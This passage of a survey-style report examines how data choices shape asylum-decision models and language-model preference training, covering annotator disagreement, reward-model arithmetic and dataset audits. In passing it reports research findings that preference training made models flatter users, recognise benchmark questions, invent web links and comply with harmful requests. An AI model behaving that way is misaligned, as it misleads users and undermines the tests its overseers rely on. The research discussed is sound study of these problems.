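Chen and Eagel handled missing values more carefully than the Danish team. About 80% of the cases in the original asylum file lacked at least one value. Chen and Eagel filled each gap with a constant and added a column to mark it, so the model could distinguish "no" from "not recorded".

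They also considered making the model more reluctant to predict refusals, because they thought rejecting someone in real danger was worse than admitting a few less deserving people. For a tool that advised applicants, they would have made it more reluctant to predict approvals, to avoid giving false hope. Both ideas are sensible, but an error in this dataset means only that the model disagreed with a judge.

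Nielsen and colleagues report that one judge on Denmark's Appeals Board had grant rates that differed significantly from the other judges' between 2012 and 2019, which became public in 2020. The public summaries do not give information about the judges, so nobody could have found this there. Omitting that information protects the judges, but it also removes the data that would be most useful for detecting arbitrary decisions.

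These comparisons are harder when assignment is not random, as in the Canadian data. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) applied three methods to 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. They compared grant rates between groups, sorted the decisions into two clusters by similarity of wording, and trained models to predict the outcome.

| Possible disparity | Grant rates | Clusters of similar texts | Predictive models |
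|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | From 0% to 100% | Matched strict and lenient judges closely in a six-judge sample | The judge's identity alone was barely better than refusing everyone |
| Year | 2.5% in 2000, 40.1% in 2012 | No significant difference | The hearing date was the strongest predictor |
| City | Ottawa 28.4 points below Winnipeg | No significant difference | Weak predictor |
| Claimant | 12.2% for LGBTQIA+ claimants, 26.3% on average | Differences by country, but not by gender or LGBTQIA+ status | All personal attributes together had 5.6% of the weight |

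An investigator who used only the first method would report large disparities between cities, while one who used either of the others might miss them. Barale and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can separate unjust differences from legally justified ones. They are right, but the results contradict each other less than the paper suggests. A predictive model gives a column little weight if other columns already contain the same information, so a city can have a low grant rate and still add almost nothing once the model includes the date and the judge.

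For the six-judge sample, the researchers picked three judges who had refused everyone and three with high grant rates. LGBTQIA+ claimants appeared more often before the strict judges, and their success rate was 54 points higher before the lenient ones. Their low overall success rate may therefore be partly due to which judges heard their claims, or the strict judges may have specialised in weaker kinds of claim. The dataset is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it contains only the decisions that the authorities released.

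A neural network that read the full text classified 94.9% of the cases correctly, compared with 79.1% for the random forest that used coded columns. The documents contain the judge's reasoning and the final decision, so the network may have learned only how judges word a refusal. Barale and colleagues suggest that future datasets mark the justifications within each text. This would let researchers check whether judges apply the same reasons consistently, but someone would still have to decide which reasons count as the same.

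### Systems that asylum authorities use in 2026

Official sources from Britain and Germany describe systems that help officials handle a case, and none that predicts whether a claim should succeed.

The British Home Office has two tools for asylum cases, according to written answers to Parliament from Alex Norris, one of its ministers. One searches the government's information about applicants' countries. The other uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, and it became operational on 27 April 2026. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, calls it an aid to casework and says officials must read all the evidence before they decide.

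The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and that the quality of their decisions did not appear to change. But specialists had already checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so these results apply only to summaries that passed the check. The evaluators measured quality by whether internal reviewers upheld the decisions, which shows whether Home Office staff agreed with each other, not whether the asylum claims were true.

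Checks on the live system are much rarer. Specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation that wants both tools suspended. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or 22%, failed. Both sources identify the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

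Summarising is also data preparation, because it involves choosing what to keep. If an applicant says "two years" early in an interview and later explains that it was nearer three, a summary that drops the explanation leaves the kind of contradiction that damaged applicants' credibility in Denmark. The Home Office has not published the model's instructions on what to include, and the Open Rights Group reports that the department does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases.

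Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software called DIAS to identify an applicant's language or dialect from speech. BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) explains the steps to caseworkers, and Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal scholarship site, describes the system as still in use in June 2026. In an information request to BAMF (FragDenStaat, *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*), researchers said they understood DIAS to cover Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, and asked where its training data came from.

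The authority uses dialect as a proxy for the applicant's country of origin. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, among other places, so even a correct dialect label cannot show which of these countries someone fled. The label could still help to expose a speaker of Egyptian Arabic who claims to be from Damascus, unless that person grew up in a family that had moved.

German opinion on such tools is fairly negative. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, describes the office's digital tools, including those that recognize dialects and read phone data, as expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* concludes that attempts to replace human judgments of credibility with technical means have led to arbitrary decisions. It also finds that the courts' method, though flawed, can produce convincing decisions.

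The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) is a German draft law on AI in migration administration. According to a summary by the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, it would let officials check an applicant's statements automatically against publicly available data if they have reasonable doubts. It would also allow software to analyse past procedures and decisions for structural patterns and ways to speed up the process. To analyse past decisions, the authority would have to make many of the choices that the Danish researchers made, including how to record a family in which only the child receives asylum.

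## Studies of the people whose preferences train language models

Developers of language models can ask a hundred people which of two answers is better, whereas an asylum file records one authority's decision and nobody can have a hundred other officials decide the same case. The developers have to choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and what to do when people disagree.

### Recruitment, instructions and ties

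Anthropic recruited the American annotators for its 2022 preference data mainly through Mechanical Turk. According to *Decoding Alignment*, the company chose the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or label quality. More than 70% of the annotators had an undergraduate or master's degree. Choosing workers by output is practical, but it isn't designed to produce a cross-section of the chatbot's users.

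*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset. About 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A model's default answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other, so annotators who would prefer something quite different cannot show it by choosing between them. The team behind the dataset therefore deliberately generated sets of answers that differ from one another.

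Annotators' instructions leave much open to interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion" and warns that annotators may use it arbitrarily.

Developers must also decide whether to allow ties. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, nobody prefers B, and 80 see no difference. If the form allows ties, A wins by 20 votes to none. If it forces a choice, about 40 of the 80 will pick each answer, and the result will be about 60 to 40. Anyone who sees only the forced votes will think that about 40 people preferred B.

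### Three ways to record a 60–40 vote

The formula given earlier for fitting a reward model is called the Bradley-Terry model. With rA and rB as the scores of the two answers, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Only the gap between two answers' scores affects the prediction of which one a person will prefer. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether either answer is good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the same point about what comparison data can identify in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

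Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer A. If the team keeps all the votes, the best-fitting gap predicts a 60% chance of choosing A. Setting the formula equal to 0.6 gives exp(−(rA − rB)) = 0.4/0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

If the team records only the majority's choice, the data look the same as after a unanimous vote for A. The reward model can then always fit this example better by widening the gap between its scores for A and the other answer. A gap of 3 predicts A with 95% probability and a gap of 5 with 99%, so the gap keeps growing until other examples or the training settings stop it. If the team drops every item with less than 70% agreement, this question is no longer in the data. The reward model will still score answers to similar questions, but it will have learned how from less disputed ones.

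| Treatment | What the training data contain | Effect on the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all votes | 60 for A, 40 for B | About 0.41 |
| Majority label | A is better | Grows until something else limits it |
| Drop items below 70% agreement | Nothing | Depends on other questions |

Two teams could agree on the vote count and still reasonably choose different treatments, with different results for users, so the choice is a value judgment by the test proposed earlier.

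Keeping all the votes does not ensure that the chatbot will reflect the minority either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formula for the last stage of training. The formula multiplies the model's original odds of giving A instead of B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If the odds were even at first, a model trained with β = 1 ends up giving A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. Engineers adjust β to keep training stable, but it can also affect how often users see the answer that 40 people preferred.

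Disagreement of this kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. Even without the pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and noted the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. Length was a likely reason in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a question about giving a gold or silver necklace deserved 356 words or 53. Mistakes in an answer, which annotators can miss or take more or less seriously, were a likely reason in only 14% and 24%.

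Reward models were poor at distinguishing disputed pairs from those on which annotators agreed. On pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, one leading open model of 2024 gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on every individual vote, and these too predicted similar score gaps between the two answers for disputed and agreed pairs. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer made this distinction better.

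### Annotators who differ in unrecorded ways

Preference data seldom record why an annotator made a choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the choice but is missing from the data. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

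Votes don't record how much each user gains or loses. Suppose 80 of 100 users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit by reading about grants, while the other 20 are poor and each gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants brings an average benefit of (20 × 10 − 80 × 1)/100 = 1.2 points, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. If the poor users each gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but the vote would be the same. No training method can therefore work out the average benefit from votes alone, however many votes are collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

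They also prove that when annotators differ in unrecorded ways, a Bradley-Terry reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer's score is its average chance of beating the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can reject an answer that would beat every other one head to head. The rule can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

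The proof doesn't show that the Borda count is the wrong rule. If the hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way, the Borda count ranks the answers in the same order as average benefit would. Where the two rules differ, someone may prefer the Borda count because it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that catering to such people could be dangerous. The proof does show that a developer who pools votes has adopted a voting rule, probably without discussing it.

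Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average benefit than medium ones, but by their figures a medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either, so training ranks it first. In another example, raising a third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences change. The selection of answers to compare can therefore determine the ranking even with unlimited data.

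Some of the missing information is easy to collect. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of judgments came from the same person allows a partial correction. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for having people compare three answers instead of two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then had them score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%.

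The harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so dropping the other half of the data would not have produced a useful chatbot. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end of the range, preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4% of pairs. It recognised helpful answers almost as well as the combined model, with 66.2% correct compared with 68.2%. Judging by the low end is a further value judgment, because it makes a serious objection to either the helpfulness or the harmlessness of an answer count heavily against it. The experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots.

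### Answers that may not be preferences

All these methods assume that annotators have preferences to pool. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of research into how people answer surveys. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers. In each case, the same person gave identical answers different scores.

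| Kind of response | Case from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but answers anyway | The reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
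| Measurement artifact: the task itself went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person gives the same answer at another time, with different wording, with the options in a different order, and on other items that involve the same value. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these tests, even if the developer meant something else.

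The researchers classified 25 of 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM as non-attitudes. They had picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the figure is weak evidence about annotation in general. In a second dataset, they compared ratings of differently worded prompts that they judged to mean the same thing, but found only three such pairs. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

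That second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

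The published percentage seems to combine two separate comparisons. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. Together these make nearly 19%. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64% of them near the middle of the intended harm scale. Verdicts on such prompts change more easily than they would in ordinary data.

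The filter for inconsistent annotators may remove some of the more discriminating ones. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 may look inconsistent, while one who reacts strongly to any mention of the subject looks reliable. The filter also makes the verdicts stricter, so a developer who worries about refusing harmless requests could reasonably reject it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

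Some researchers would object that inconsistent answers still contain information. In a random-utility model, a person's liking for an answer has a stable part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next. Someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for it, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Discarding that person's answers would waste this information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this model is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but reply that it provides no way to distinguish those preferences from answers with no view behind them, or from answers that depend on wording and order.

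How much this matters depends on how annotators without a view choose. Suppose that 20 of the 100 annotators in the 60–40 vote have no view. If they choose at random, about 10 of them pick A, and the other 80 annotators must have split 50 to 30. The random votes narrow A's lead but don't change the winner, so the objection holds. If all 20 pick whichever answer comes first, and that is A, the other 80 must have split evenly, and A has a majority only because it was shown first. Showing half the annotators the answers in the opposite order would fix this without excluding anybody.

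Working conditions might also bias annotators' judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress changes which answers people reward, and that adding annotators under the same conditions would not cancel the effect. This hypothesis is untested. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who label harmful content, and little comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

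### Shared words with different meanings

PRISM also asked people to describe in their own words how an AI system should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 replies, which averaged 40 words. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, but relatively few were from Africa, Asia or South America. One researcher coded every reply for about 50 values, marking whether the person wanted each value, rejected it or had mixed views. A second person independently coded a tenth of the replies, and a language model coded all of them.

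Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who asked for truth used words like "factual" or "accurate" without elaborating, but those who explained themselves meant different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, and others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted it to state unpopular views and reject "political correctness". These requests call for different answers on a question where experts agree but a vocal minority disagrees with them.

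People disagreed about other values. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them, often because they saw them as censorship. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two answers cannot express, such as that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

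Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such differences. The conflict over guardrails is good evidence for this. The different meanings of truthfulness are weaker evidence, because a single answer can often cite experts, describe the dissent and admit uncertainty. Respondents also gave only what came to mind first, so the 51% who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The coding was itself a form of annotation, and the two human coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They seem to have had stable but different ideas of what codes such as "helpful" meant.

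### Disagreement as noise, signal or an end in itself

*Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) describes how views of disagreement among annotators have changed. Early language-processing tasks, such as finding people's names in a text, seemed to have one right answer, so researchers treated disagreement as noise and tried to remove it. That is still sensible when an annotator has clicked the wrong button.

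As tasks became more subjective, some researchers began to treat disagreement between annotators as information that could improve a model's predictions. Li and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that adjusting safety models to individual annotators significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings. But annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limited how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a dataset that records every annotator's age and politics may miss most of the reasons why they disagree.

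Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). If a minority's votes don't improve a model's predictions, a developer who values disagreement only as a signal can drop them, but Xu and colleagues would keep them because those people's values deserve representation. They compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling and also publishes the dissenting opinions.

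It is less clear whom the preserved votes would represent. The annotators were not elected, and a record of how a few hundred crowdworkers disagree does not show a developer how the public disagrees. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting annotators as carefully as survey respondents. They also admit that real differences are hard to separate from errors in practice.

Their proposal to publish each annotator's votes makes sense on any of these views, because readers can still calculate the majority from the votes, and they can't recover the votes if only the majority is published. NVIDIA first released HelpSteer2 with only average scores and later added the individual ones.

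### Models as annotators

AI models now supply many of the comparisons, and by some measures they do this better than a person. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model labelled the values expressed in 4,562 social media posts. Its labels differed from the average human label by 0.95 points on average, while individual annotators' labels differed from the average of the other annotators' by 1.07 points.

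A model whose judgments are close to the average can still fail to show how much people disagree. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a model that always picks A agrees with the majority every time, but asking it a hundred times produces about 100 votes for A and none for B. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do, so using them for contested tasks such as detecting hate speech may hide legitimate disagreement.

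The effect of replacing human ratings with a model's depends on the task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaced some of the human ratings in two datasets. Overall agreement hardly changed for film ratings, but it fell for judgments of whether political claims were true, because the model avoided the labels "true" and "false" and gave ratings near the middle of the scale.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human annotators in 14 studies. Most of the models' disagreements with people, and with each other, were about texts that also divided people. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than faults in the models. A developer could therefore use several models to find disputed items cheaply and send those to people, though the models' answers would not show how many people hold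 each view.

Models were also weaker on matters of taste in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which measured how often different annotation methods matched an earlier set of human labels:

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Model with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

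The model alone trailed people by 6 points on objective comparisons and by 13 on subjective ones. The last method matched the earlier labels better than people working alone did. On subjective questions, this may only mean that it reproduced the original annotators' tastes more consistently.

Developers who use a model as an annotator usually give it written principles, which can conflict or fail to settle a case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* found that models trained on safety data develop their own ways of interpreting and applying such principles, which differ from those of human annotators. The choice of model can therefore affect the annotations, as the choice of human annotators can.

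Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with models used to judge chatbots in tests. The judges consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed, and gave chatbots lower scores for asking what an unclear request meant or for refusing an unsafe one. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask such questions would have to find a judge that can recognise a tie or remove the disputed items from the test, as Zhang and colleagues did for one benchmark.

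## Audits of preference datasets, text filters and reward models

An auditor who cannot question the annotators can still look for patterns in their labels or in the scores of a model trained on those labels. Both methods require someone to decide what counts as a pattern.

### Counting values from a fixed list

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values appear in three datasets that developers use to train chatbots. To make a list of values, they searched nine journals on ethics, philosophy and technology for the phrase "human value", gave each paper they kept one value according to its main theme, and grouped similar themes. This produced seven broad values: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice with human and animal rights.

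Five researchers then attached one of these values to each of 6,501 texts from Anthropic's 2022 preference data. After some practice, all five labelled the same 200 texts independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect agreement. They used the 6,501 labels to train a classifier, which labelled about 410,000 texts: all of Anthropic's data, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca GPT-4. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct. The classifier was noticeably worse at recognising empathy and well-being than the other five values.

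| Value | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over social and civic values, and they worry about using such models in medicine or law enforcement. But a reward model learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and the two Anthropic columns are almost identical. Both answers respond to the same request, so the labels seem mostly to reflect the topic of the request. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (words or word fragments) of each text, so in a long conversation it may not have reached the answers that annotators were comparing. For WebGPT,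 the researchers used the first answer of each pair, whether or not it was the preferred one.

The audit is therefore good evidence of what people asked about, but little can be inferred from it about what annotators rewarded. The range of questions still matters because a model can't learn much about answering questions on rights from a dataset that contains hardly any.

The counts also depend on how the values are divided into categories. Obi and colleagues count a question about where to get a flu vaccination as information seeking, but one about the fastest way to lose ten pounds as well-being. A team that counted both as well-being would report more of it in the same data. Honesty has no category (trustworthiness comes under duty), so the counts don't measure how much of it a dataset contains. The high agreement shows that five people who had practised together applied the categories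 consistently, but another team might have defined them differently.

Reading the texts also turned up examples the counts would have missed. In one, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer suggested calling women "Wombo". However, the annotator only had to pick the better of two answers, and both may have been bad.

### Finding what the labels reward

Auditors can use software to find how the two answers in a pair differ, without starting from a ready-made list of differences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

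The software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Nobody specifies the features in advance. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which it is strong. Another model applies that description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its actual values better than chance. They then estimate how the feature relates to the votes, using the Bradley-Terry formula with α + β*z* + γℓ in place of the gap between two scores. Here *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The regression fits α, β and γ to the votes, and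 β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. Including ℓ keeps β from being large merely because the feature makes answers longer.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where the public votes between chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
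| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may receive contradictory lessons about when to refuse.

The sustainability result in Community Alignment was probably unintended. The labels do disfavour sustainability, but they are poor evidence of what the annotators think about environmentalism. 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. An annotator who wants a cheap hotel may reject the eco-friendly one without having any view on the climate. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including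 in answers to people who ask about it.

Such an audit can also show which preferences a dataset cannot record. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in substance.

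The features capture much, but not all, of what makes the votes predictable. On the researchers' measure, random guessing scores 0.5, the features score 0.672, and a full reward model scores 0.766. Where Community Alignment annotators had written down their reasons, an active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. These results are correlations, and Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn from a feature that had no influence on the annotator's choice.

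They also used the audit to change the data. In LMArena, they swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which one answer refused and the other gave unsafe content, so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. With 1,000 swaps, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

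Swapping the labels overrules the people who voted. That may well be right when the winning answer explains how to commit a crime. It is more debatable when voters prefer answers with sexual or intimate roleplay, another pattern that Movva and colleagues describe as misaligned. A company whose customers are all adults could reasonably keep those votes as they are.

### Predicting what a model will learn

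A model does not always learn the patterns in the labels it is trained on. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting the effects of training on Dolci, an open preference dataset from the team behind the Olmo language models, and then training on it. They took features from inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B and grouped related ones together. For each group, they compared how often it was active in preferred and in rejected answers, and predicted that training would make the model's answers more like the preferred ones in that respect.

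The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization and compared its answers before and after. For patterns across whole regions of the dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. For patterns tied to one kind of request, they accounted for 58%, partly because some of these requests make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so predictions for other kinds of use might be less accurate.

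The audit found many examples in Dolci that reward complying with unsafe requests, which the dataset's makers are very unlikely to have wanted. Training on Dolci's preferences made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so a developer who cares mainly about needless refusals might see part of the change as an improvement.

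Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of blocking the unwanted lesson. The most consistent was to subtract a penalty from the reward,

*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*,

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. This raised refusals of harmful requests, in some cases above the level before preference training, while keeping much of the gain in general ability. Someone has to choose λ, and with it how much ability to give up for more refusals.

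Narrower habits were harder to remove. Training on Dolci also led models to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from and invent web links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. An auditor can therefore find a value-laden pattern that the developer struggles to remove.

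### Scoring every possible word

Some audits test the reward model directly instead of examining the labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

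Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minorities, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals".

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Among roughly 7,500 items, visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample and see pictures with the items, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

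A low score does not necessarily mean that the model treats a group as bad. In one model, answers containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring found for both the "greatest" and the "worst" thing ever, which looks more like a penalty on the word than a negative judgment of the people. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity terms appear mostly in unsafe or rejected training examples, so efforts to make chatbots harmless teach the reward model to give low scores to any mention of these groups. They did not test this explanation. One-word answers also differ greatly from normal use, and Movva and colleagues doubt that the results apply to realistic requests.

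*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows that the difference between "love" and "freedom" comes at least partly from the pretrained models rather than the annotators. The study used a psychologists' word list that separates agency (success, ability, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship). Over 54 versions of the question, the same ten reward models split by base model, with those built on Llama ranking agency words higher and those built on Gemma ranking communion words higher. The difference was moderate, and even the Llama group's ten top-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average.

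The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same preference data and settings. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training and was still there after 77,000 comparisons. With a different dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Before any preference training, the original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to words.

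Two teams that start from different base models could therefore use the same annotators, instructions and votes and still get reward models with different values. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers choose values as much as performance when they choose a base model. That is a fair conclusion about reward models, but the study did not use them to train any chatbots. The strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot during training also affects how much of a reward model's preference users would notice, as the earlier arithmetic on a 60–40 vote shows.

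### Filters on web text

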